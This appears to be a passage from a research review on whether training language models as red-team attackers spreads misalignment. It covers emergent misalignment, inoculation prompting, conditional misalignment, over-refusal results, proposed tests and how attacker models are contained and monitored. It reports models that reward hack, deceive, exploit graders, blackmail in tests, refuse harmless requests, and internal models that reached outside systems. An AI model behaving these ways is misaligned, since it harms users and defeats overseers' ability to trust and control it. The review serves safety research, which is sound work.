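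In the second comparison, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in these models, and they suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. An attacker's role prompt also asks openly for the harmful text, and in Self-RedTeam it presents the job as help for developers. However, asking openly does not fully prevent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested such models with questions worded like the teaching requests, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%.

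The third comparison changed who appeared to write the code. The researchers fine-tuned a base model, which had learned only to predict text, on conversations that labelled the code's author either as an assistant or as a second user. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Apparent author of the code | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.6% | 58.2% |
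| Second user | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The training affected the assistant far more when the harmful text appeared under the assistant's label. In self-play, the model normally writes an attack as a reply to its role prompt, so the attack probably appears under that label. A developer could instead train the model to write the attack as a user's message, which is how the defender will receive it. The table suggests this would reduce the spread, but the approach would need testing on attackers.

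Evans (2025), one of the researchers, gave an informal explanation in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. An aligned assistant is unlikely to write undisclosed security flaws, and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A simplified calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the model's behaviour is a mixture of an ordinary character and a malicious one. After n training examples,

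odds of malicious = starting odds × (p_m / p_o)ⁿ

where p_m and p_o are the probabilities that the malicious and ordinary characters would write the training reply. If the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 and the malicious character is twice as likely to write each reply, the odds pass 100 to 1 after 20 examples. If the user asked for the flawed code, the ordinary character would write it too. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the odds would barely move. A neural network doesn't literally keep such odds, but the calculation shows why the same replies can have different effects depending on the request.

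Evans points out that the model could fit the data by being malicious only when it writes code. But every training example is bad, so nothing rewards it for staying aligned elsewhere. Self-play differs in that it rewards the defender for safe and helpful answers throughout training.

Betley and colleagues say that fine-tuning for red teaming is a common kind of narrow training that could lead to broader misalignment. Their control experiment, in which users asked for the insecure code, suggests this is less likely for attackers whose role prompt asks for attacks.

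### Three explanations and what they predict for attackers

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters, or personas, that a model learns from human writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then amplified each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens a character that would write the training replies, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. *Data Attribution of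 Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly suggests that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role.

On this account, attacker training would spread if a malicious character is more likely to write the attacks than a conscientious tester is. Two of Wang and colleagues' findings make this plausible:

- The toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, which are a common kind of attack.
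- Misalignment emerged in reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

A developer might also detect this spread early by measuring the toxic persona feature in an attacker at intervals during training. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before misalignment appeared in the tests. The measurements should use ordinary questions, because attack text may activate the feature even in an unchanged model.

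Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had models play 100 personas and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each one. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a persona answered the same question fell by 75% after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. In a separate test without personas, GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table without error, which suggests it had not just lost the ability to follow instructions.

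If attacker training has this effect, it would make the model erratic more than steadily hostile. That would be especially harmful when the roles share weights. If the model followed its role prompt less reliably, it could produce attacks as the defender and refusals as the attacker. But self-play, unlike training on insecure code, rewards the model for keeping the roles apart. A tester could ask the model the same question many times under each role prompt, before and after self-play, and compare how much its answers vary.

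Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model's misalignment on a question depends on how closely the question resembles the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions and on the training prompts. They then measured the distance from each question to the average of the training prompts:

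distance = 1 − cos(question, training average)

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. For the original models it was −0.07. The relationship held across many layers, but Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer for each model, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single question less well.

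They also rewrote training data in a different format with the same content. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when they turned advice into code, and insecure code had a stronger effect when they presented it as advice. Format matters for attackers because their training tasks differ widely between methods. Self-RedTeam's attacker learns from instructions to rewrite a request, so by this account any change should be strongest on similar writing tasks and weaker on tasks such as arithmetic. GPT-Red trains inside jobs that involve email, web pages and code, so a change could spread more easily to ordinary work of that kind. A developer could calculate the distances before training and test the closest kinds of work first.

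Li and colleagues see their results as evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil persona. When they prompted a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, distance had no such effect. Removing an insecure-code model's misalignment direction from a bad-medical-advice model also made the medical model worse, so a single internal direction doesn't explain every case. But a persona could also become active only to the extent that a question resembles the training data. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with one general switch, but they don't rule out persona features as part of the mechanism.

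For attackers, the distance account helps predict where to look for changes in behaviour, and the persona account offers a way to detect a change that ordinary questions miss. A good test would use both and include tasks very different from the attack task.

### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting means explicitly asking for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it when not asked. Tan and colleagues describe a simple procedure for supervised fine-tuning:

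1. Take training data that contains both a useful behaviour and an unwanted one.
2. Add a short instruction to each example that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Leave the replies unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model on the modified data.
4. Remove the instruction when testing or deploying the model.

In the simplest demonstration, every training reply answered a maths problem in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

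Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In the calculation above, the instruction brings the ratio closer to 1. Its meaning matters, since a similar-looking instruction that described coding but not the flaws gave no protection.

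Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating at coding tests, false patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery and abusive replies. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the comparison failed because the untrained model didn't follow the instructions at all, but inoculation still helped. Small changes in wording could also matter, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

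Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked, and one of those two also became more likely to comply with other harmful requests. Inoculation can therefore reduce unprompted bad behaviour while making a model more willing to misbehave on request. This might be acceptable for an attacker that only authorised staff can use, but it would be less acceptable for a public model that shares the attacker's weights.

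Inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, at least in some settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Dubiński and colleagues report that models that learned to reward hack also became broadly misaligned, and that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation to train its production models.

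Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in *Shallow Beliefs* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation also became more misaligned in other settings, including tests where they could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Inoculated models, which were told during training that cheating was acceptable, still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so the result may depend on the model or the setup.

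In another experiment, a model was trained before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, in an attempt to inoculate it. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after it learned to cheat it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. The protection in these experiments came from instructions that were present while the model learned to cheat. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that teaching a model to approve of red teaming will protect it during attacker training.

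### Does an attacker's role prompt inoculate it?

An attacker's role prompt has the main feature of an inoculation prompt, because it asks for harmful text in every attack round and is absent in ordinary use. Self-RedTeam has two other features that may help. Its attacker learns from attacks it wrote itself, and it reasons before writing them. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features separately in supervised fine-tuning, using models trained to give obviously wrong answers. They then measured misalignment with the inoculation prompt present:

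- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's replies.
- DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% after training on replies with reasoning. A version with the reasoning removed had a rate of 6.3%, so the reply format may explain part of the improvement.

Training on its own replies did not substantially help Qwen3-32B, however, and Self-RedTeam mostly uses older Qwen models.

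A role prompt may also inoculate some attackers better than others. If prompts that draw out more bad behaviour inoculate better, Qwen attackers that almost always accept the task should get more protection than a Llama attacker that refuses a quarter of the time. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that some inoculation prompts failed to draw out harmful advice, perhaps because the model refused, while an instruction to play a villain drew out more. An openly villainous role prompt might therefore inoculate an attacker better than a respectable one, but it could also make hostility easier to trigger later.

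A stronger objection is that the role prompt covers fooling the defender, but not the other things the attacker learns, such as fooling the grader or breaking the rules of the exercise. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers do learn to exploit grading errors. Reward hacking is known to lead to broad misalignment, so this cheating could have the same effect despite the role prompt. Instructing the model that it may exploit the grader might prevent this, but would also encourage invalid attacks. Reliable validity checks would avoid this trade-off because training would no longer reward the cheating.

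Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that inoculation may also become less effective over more training steps, possibly because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. A role prompt that protects an attacker in a short run might not do so in a run as large as GPT-Red's.

A role prompt probably reduces the spread of hostility if it clearly requests the attacks and gives a legitimate reason for them. The closest control, which used insecure code written for teaching, supports this. But that control involved supervised fine-tuning on harmful code, whereas attacker training also rewards successful deception. A direct test would train two attackers on the same tasks, one with an ordinary role prompt and one with a prompt that explains the task without presenting it as authorised or acceptable. It would then compare their behaviour without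 the prompts.

### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour in place but tie it to particular contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They compared models on ordinary questions and on questions with a cue from training, such as a request to format the answer as code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
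|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign examples | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code with an inoculation prompt | Near 0 | Up to 31% |

Cues that don't ask for harm can also bring out misalignment. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction became misaligned under a prompt that called the model "maximally truth-seeking". In another experiment, the researchers used inoculation to stop a model from adopting Hitler's persona, but an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that in models trained by reinforcement learning, negating the inoculation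 prompt often still brought out misaligned answers.

For an attacker, likely cues include its role prompt, instructions that mention red teaming or safety testing, and requests to rewrite a message so that another model will accept it. These could also appear in legitimate work, such as when a security company asks an assistant to summarise a report on jailbreaks. In shared-weight self-play, the defender also reads attack text throughout training, but the reward teaches it to respond safely to that text. Training gives less protection on ordinary tasks that resemble the attacker's instructions but that neither role practises. A test that only removes the role prompt could miss these cases, so it should also include harmless tasks with similar wording.

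If the model writes an attack when given its original role prompt again, it shows only that it is willing to attack when asked. But if it also lies to its user about something unrelated, the role prompt has triggered harmful behaviour that nobody requested. That would be conditional hostility, even if the model behaved well on every ordinary test.

### Repairing a model after training

Further training on good examples can quickly reverse emergent misalignment on the standard tests. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers 15.0% of the time after training on insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code reduced this rate to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% after 35 steps, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours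 had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

The 0.41% rate with a coding cue in the table shows that some misalignment can remain even after a larger repair, though this rate is far below those in the models that mixed insecure code with benign chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found more remaining misalignment. After safety training on chat-like prompts, it disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer repairing an attacker should therefore train it on examples of the kinds of work it will do, then test it on different examples of that work.

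Mixing good examples into the original training may not prevent misalignment either. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once bad examples made up 25% of health data or 75% of code data. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites half of the seeds and the defender answers all of them, so about a third of the self-play examples come from the attacker. Half of those start from benign seeds, and the supervised data lowers the attacker's share further. Based on this rough comparison, a large effect on ordinary questions seems unlikely, but Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

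### Defences during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared methods that change the training itself. A useful defence must prevent misalignment from spreading but still let the model learn its task. The second requirement is especially important for an attacker, because it is trained specifically to learn to attack.

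A penalty for departing from the original model reduced emergent misalignment but interfered with tasks that required very different behaviour. Another method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. It worked well in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could prevent the model from learning its task. Inoculation prompts had the same problem in reinforcement learning, and they protected a 32-billion-parameter model better than a 7-billion-parameter one.

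The best overall method mixed in harmless examples that an aligned model found much more predictable than misaligned models did. Kaczér and colleagues ranked each example by

(L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where L_mis and L_al are the average losses of the misaligned models and the aligned model on the reply, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. A lower loss means that a model finds the reply more predictable. If the losses are 3 and 2, the score is about 0.5, while losses of 4 and 2 give about 1, so the second example is more useful. The researchers also removed refusals, which had ranked highly but made the models less coherent. The selected examples reduced the spread of misalignment while still allowing the model to learn the narrow harmful task, which is what a developer would want for an attacker.

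Random harmless examples worked less well. In a 2025 comparison of seven methods, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues also found that just adding alignment data was not enough. Penalising changes in the model's behaviour on that data worked better than more sophisticated methods. A developer could similarly extend Self-RedTeam's penalty for drift to ordinary work, such as negotiation and email, where the attacker's behaviour should stay the same. The developer could then weaken the penalty on attack text, but would still need to test the model on cues that resemble the attacker's role prompt.

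## What tests of self-play models show about behaviour outside the attacker role

The experiments on emergent misalignment trained models on bad code and bad advice, so they apply to attackers only by analogy. For models that have actually played the attacker, the best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained each of their five models both with and without the attacker role. In the defender-only runs, the model answered a fixed set of requests and never wrote an attack. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

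| Training | Disguised harmful requests: failed | Disguised harmless requests: answered | Plain harmless requests: answered | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.91 | 51.8% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 22.51 | 52.2% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 20.99 | 52.4% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 37.73 | 51.8% |
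| Defender-only, with supervised data | 50.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.50 | 51.5% |
| Self-play, with supervised data | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.09 | 51.2% |

The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests are worded like attacks. The plain harmless requests come from XSTest. AlpacaEval measures conversational quality as the percentage of replies that a judge model rates above those of a strong reference model, corrected for length. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test about popular misconceptions.

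### Refusals and needless caution

The self-play model helped with far fewer harmful requests than the defender-only model, whereas it might have helped with more if habits from the attacker role had carried over to the defender's behaviour. The other four models also helped with fewer after self-play than after defender-only training, both with and without the supervised data. The gap was smallest for the Llama model with supervised data, which failed on 21.4% of disguised harmful requests after self-play and 25.9% after defender-only training.

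The attacker role therefore did not make these models more compliant overall, but the comparison could miss a small increase in compliance caused by that role, because self-play also gives the defender disguised requests to practise on and 50% more training examples. If this extra practice cut the failure rate by 30 points and the attacker role added 6, the rate would fall by 24 points, about what the table shows for training without supervised data. AdvGame's defender also became much harder to break, although it shares no weights with its attacker. The safety gain therefore probably comes from facing an adaptive attacker, and a model can get it without playing the attacker itself.

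Another possible problem is that WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the training reward, also scored many of the tests, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and testing it with WildGuard. This model failed on 44.1% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard. Other judges scored the tests of attacks that adapt to their target, and the 14-billion-parameter model improved on these too. The success rate of PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single message, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

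All five models answered fewer of the disguised harmless requests after self-play than after defender-only training, both with and without the supervised data. The difference was small for the largest Qwen model, but without supervised data Llama answered 85.2% after self-play, compared with 95.2% after defender-only training. On XSTest's plain harmless requests, the answer rates after the two kinds of training never differed by more than 1.7 points, so self-play seems to make the models more cautious mostly about requests that resemble attacks.

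This suspicion probably comes partly from training as the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports a separate test in which Meta's researchers trained Llama with the public Self-RedTeam code. The share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 72.8%. AdvGame's Llama defender answered only 69.9%, even though it had never written an attack.

A refusal score can be very misleading by itself. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activity during training. Llama trained with the latter method failed on only 13.8% of disguised harmful requests, but it answered just 0.4% of XSTest's harmless ones. The self-play model failed on 19.2% of the harmful requests and answered 94.8% of the harmless ones.

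### Conversation, knowledge and truthfulness

In this model, the drop in AlpacaEval from 36.91 to 20.99 is associated with the hidden reasoning format, not the attacker role. The defender-only model fell almost as far, to 22.51, while the self-play model trained without hidden reasoning scored 37.73. That model played for the same reward, so the game's reward is also an unlikely cause.

IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow instructions, shows the same pattern. The original model met all the instructions for 80.4% of prompts, the defender-only model for 68.5%, the self-play model for 69.1%, and the self-play model without hidden reasoning for 79.9%.

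Llama's results are less clear. Self-play without hidden reasoning lowered its AlpacaEval score of 24.74 by 1.4 points, and defender-only training with the reasoning format lowered it by 2.9, but self-play with hidden reasoning lowered it by 7.1. The attacker role may therefore contribute to the drop when the model also has to learn the format. Leaving out the hidden reasoning isn't a good remedy, because Llama then answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests.

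On TruthfulQA, scores after self-play and defender-only training differed by at most 0.5 points across the four models for which Liu and colleagues report them. That is less than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.7 points with 817 questions. However, the test only requires a model to pick the true statement from a list. Lying also requires knowing the truth, so a model could get a perfect score and still deceive people when it had something to gain.

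La Malfa and colleagues found larger losses in the smallest Qwen model, which has 3 billion parameters. More than half of the drop in its average reasoning score came from one common-sense test, where its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 50.3%. It also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 96.0% to 93.2%.

Part of the reasoning loss may have occurred because the trained model kept its knowledge but became worse at presenting answers in the required format. La Malfa and colleagues asked models to put their answers between special markers, and at this size scores on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 75.2% to 66.8%. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary chat format and found almost no change, with 45.7% before training and 45.0% or 45.8% after self-play, depending on whether they used the supervised data. La Malfa and colleagues also had no defender-only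 model for comparison, so their results can't show whether the attacker role caused the loss.

### What these tests leave out

All of these tests measure how well a model handles a question or request, and none gives it a reason to mislead anyone. Good refusal scores don't rule out hostility, since the insecure-code models also mostly refused explicit harmful requests.

The tests also cover few of the situations in which a disposition could appear. Liu and colleagues ran the safety tests in the defender's reasoning format and the knowledge tests in the ordinary chat format. They did not test how the model handles an unrelated task under the attacker's prompt, which they used only to study attacks.

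A limited search of research preprints found no study that tests a trained red-team attacker, or a model trained to play both roles, for unprompted deception, manipulation or hostility. The search did not cover company reports or other web pages, so such a test may exist. The closest studies measure skill or willingness:

- *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained a safety-tuned model to attack and then gave it goals that it had not seen in training. It improved on these as well, so attack skill can generalise to new goals. But each test still told the model to attack.
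- *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attacker training taught a model to overcome its refusal to write attacks. This is a change in willingness, and it could extend to other harmful requests.
- Wang and colleagues, who developed Safety Self-Play, and Tan and colleagues, who developed TriPlay-RL, mainly measured attack success, variety, refusals and general ability.

Wallace and colleagues report no honesty test for GPT-Red. An easy first step would be to run the standard refusal tests on a separate attacker without its role prompt. If it had become willing to help with harmful requests unrelated to red teaming, the change would extend beyond the task it was trained on. Testing for hostility needs a different design.

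### An experiment that would measure disposition

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a useful standard for such a test. It counts behaviour as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it to increase, both the prompts and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and the change isn't just a loss of ability. Its benchmark checks these conditions with matched harmless training, test topics from other domains and measures of general capability.

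An experiment on self-play could meet the same standard with five versions of one model:

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Shows what the model did before training |
| Defender-only | Answers attacks recorded from the shared model's training | Gives the same practice against attacks, without writing them |
| Shared | Plays both attacker and defender | Tests the full effect of self-play |
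| Separate attacker | Writes attacks while another model defends | Tests attacker training without the defender's safety rewards |
| Puzzle game | Writes and solves fair puzzles, and the writer wins when the solver fails | Keeps the competition and the two roles, but removes deception and harm |

Using the recorded attacks would fix the main weakness in Liu and colleagues' comparison, because the defender-only and shared models would train on the same disguised requests. The defender-only model could do neutral rewriting tasks in place of the attacker's share of the training, so that both models train for the same amount. The experimenters should do the runs first without the supervised chat data, which could mask a change, and then with it.

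Each version would do the same tasks in three settings: ordinary chat with no role prompt, chat with the defender's prompt, and harmless work that resembles the attacker's instructions. For the last setting, the tester could keep the system prompt that describes the model as a red-teaming assistant but ask it to summarise a safety report or handle a delivery. The tester would use this setting to check for the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

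Honesty is the easiest trait to score. The model could represent a supplier whose private records show that an order will arrive on 14 March, while the buyer's assistant asks for it by 10 March. A program would check the date the model gives against the records. Before the negotiation, the tester would ask the model a neutral question about the date and discard cases where it answered wrongly, so that honest mistakes would not count as lies.

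To measure manipulation, the tester could have the model advise a customer choosing between two plans. The more expensive plan doesn't suit the customer, but it earns the model's employer a commission. Judges who don't know which version of the model wrote each reply would count invented deadlines and concealed drawbacks. The experiment should use more than one judge, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that misalignment results vary with the judge and scoring threshold.

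To test whether a model will give up points to harm another player, a tester could offer it a choice between (3,3) and (2,0), the payoffs from the earlier discussion of spite, without mentioning a contest. The model's own payoff is listed first. The tester should also offer a choice between (3,3) and (2,3). Choosing (2,3) loses the model a point without hurting anyone, so it would suggest confusion or indifference to the payoffs. If a model chose (2,0) in 9% of cases and (2,3) in 7%, only the difference of about 2 percentage points would be possible evidence of spite.

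The experimenters should report these measures separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions can behave badly in different ways. If the measures were combined into one score, readers could miss that an attacker had become more manipulative but no more spiteful.

Detecting small effects would require many test cases. A tester would need roughly 770 independent scenarios for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would also need several training runs of each version. In Liu and colleagues' tests of eight Llama checkpoints, the failure rate on disguised harmful requests had a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so a difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

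The experiment would be practical for models of the size Liu and colleagues used. Their runs took two to four hours each, so eight runs of each of the four trained versions would take about 64 to 128 hours on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. Using a separate attacker would take more compute because it requires a second model.

However, finding no misalignment in such small models would be weak evidence. Kaczér and colleagues note that emergent misalignment was much less evident in Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters than in GPT-4o. The experiment should therefore include a copy of the same model trained on insecure code. If the tests didn't detect misalignment in that copy, finding none in the shared model would mean little, and the experimenters would need a larger model or more sensitive tests.

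### How to interpret the results

Different patterns of results would support different views of what attacker training does:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In ordinary chat, the shared model lies, manipulates or causes costly harm more often than both the defender-only and puzzle-game models | Writing attacks left a lasting hostile disposition |
| The same increase appears only in work that resembles the attacker's instructions | The hostility is conditional on cues from training |
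| The separate attacker becomes more hostile, but the shared model does not | The defender's training offsets the effect of the attacker role |
| The shared and puzzle-game models change equally, and the defender-only model does not | Competition or playing two roles caused the change |
| All the trained versions change equally | Fine-tuning or the reasoning format caused the change |
| Lying increases, but costly harm does not | The model learned to deceive as a means of winning, without spite |
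| Only the copy trained on insecure code changes | Any effect of attacker training is too small for these tests to detect in this model |

The shared model might also become more honest than the original even if playing the attacker reduced its honesty, because the defender's training could have improved honesty by more. The defender-only model would help to separate the two effects. If it became more honest than the shared model, playing the attacker would have left the shared model less honest than it would otherwise have been.

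Test results for a separate attacker would matter most to a developer that keeps its attackers for later use. If an attacker is skilled and willing to attack but otherwise honest, the developer mainly needs to protect it from misuse. If it also lies or manipulates when nobody asks it to, the developer can't fully trust its reports on its own red-teaming work.

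## How developers keep, share or discard attacker models

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it deploys. The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is not a product and that OpenAI will not release it. OpenAI says in its post on the project that keeping GPT-Red separate stops adversaries from obtaining its malicious capabilities. This concern about misuse would apply equally to an attacker model that was honest in everything else it did, because a thief could still order it to attack.

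If GPT-Red had hostile tendencies of its own, keeping it internal would stop outsiders from running it, but it would still work close to OpenAI's own systems, with a command line and access to other models. The most important safeguards would then be limits on the networks it could reach, records of its actions and people to check those records.

### What is public about GPT-Red's containment

OpenAI's paper and post on GPT-Red don't state who may run the model, how the company monitors it or how long it will keep it. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that they wanted an attacker that would work in different production environments, including when OpenAI employees deploy it in diverse ways, so they seem to have expected use beyond their own experiments.

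OpenAI has published more about its internal models in general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes testing the alignment of internally deployed models and monitoring them closely. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools. GPT-Red needs tools to work, so the monitoring presumably covers it.

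An attacker model is unusually hard to monitor. Monitors normally look for deception and attempts to get around security, and GPT-Red does both when it works as intended. A monitor would have to check each action against the attacker's assignment. For example, it would have to allow a forged administrator message sent to the assigned defender but flag one used to get into the server that runs the exercise.

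In July 2026, internal OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards reached outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and not to GPT-Red.

One drawback of keeping GPT-Red internal is that independent researchers can't test it for unprompted hostility. OpenAI could invite outsiders to do this under supervision. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, set a precedent when they independently investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident.

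### What open research shares

Academic groups and Meta's researchers have been more willing to treat attackers as something to share. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame's attacker as ready to use on any model. That is optimistic, since the attacker succeeded less often against Llama than the three established methods did. A shared attacker could still help small developers who can't afford to train their own.

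Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with Self-RedTeam need extra safeguards, particularly because of the attacker role. They suggest three:

- A system prompt could describe the features of the attack instructions and tell the model to refuse anything that matches them.
- A safety classifier such as LlamaGuard could read requests and replies as the model runs, and stop it when an attack appears.
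- A download page could require users to acknowledge the risks and agree to use the model only for legitimate purposes.

A system prompt and a classifier work as safeguards only while the developer runs the model. The system prompt is text that the operator puts in front of each conversation, and the classifier is a separate program that the operator chooses to run. Neither is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can write a different system prompt and leave out the classifier, and the model will still run normally. The user agreement remains, but it is a promise with no technical enforcement, and someone who gets a copy of the model from another user may never see it.

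Liu and colleagues expect the system prompt to block only straightforward attempts, even on a developer's own servers, so they recommend the classifier. The rule in the prompt would also put a description of the attack instructions into every conversation. That could bring back behaviour that was otherwise absent, as wording similar to the training prompt did in the experiments on conditional misalignment. A developer should test the model with and without the rule before relying on it.

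Withholding an attacker's weights does little to stop others from building a similar one when the code is public and training is quick. Meta's researchers trained their own Llama model with the public Self-RedTeam code, and a typical run takes a few hours. GPT-Red is much harder to reproduce. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, as saying that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

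The added danger from a small open attacker also depends on what people can already download. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, is good at jailbreaking other models without any attacker training, so a 7-billion-parameter attacker probably adds little danger. The case for keeping GPT-Red internal is much stronger. It outperformed GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models of its time, so releasing it would give adversaries something they don't have.

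### Deleting, storing or reusing a separate attacker

A developer that trained its attacker as a separate model can delete the weights, along with any backups and intermediate checkpoints, and keep the attacks it wrote as a test set. But such a set becomes less useful as models improve. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, so those attacks can no longer distinguish it from a more robust model. A developer that keeps the attacker can use it to search each new model for new weaknesses.

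This is the main reason to keep an attacker as an evaluator, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But a defender trained on an attacker's attacks will look good when the same attacker tests it. For one of its tests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded all agentic coding tasks from this robustness training so that it could test the model on an unfamiliar kind of work. These precautions cover new attacks and new settings, but the first test's attacks still come from the attacker that supplied the training data. A second attacker that took no part in training would be a more independent check.

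A developer who keeps an attacker model as an evaluator doesn't have to trust its honesty as much if a program decides whether each attack worked. For example, the program can check whether a secret key was sent to an outside address, whatever the attacker reports. But this check can't show whether the attacker found a weakness and held it back. To test for that, the developer could plant known weaknesses in a test model and count how many the attacker exploits.

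A developer can also encrypt a model and restrict access to it instead of deleting it. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted an internal research prototype and restricted it from research access. Storing an attacker this way would preserve it for later tests of its disposition. The stored copy could still leak, so the developer has to weigh that risk against the value of those tests.

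### Removing an adapter or retraining

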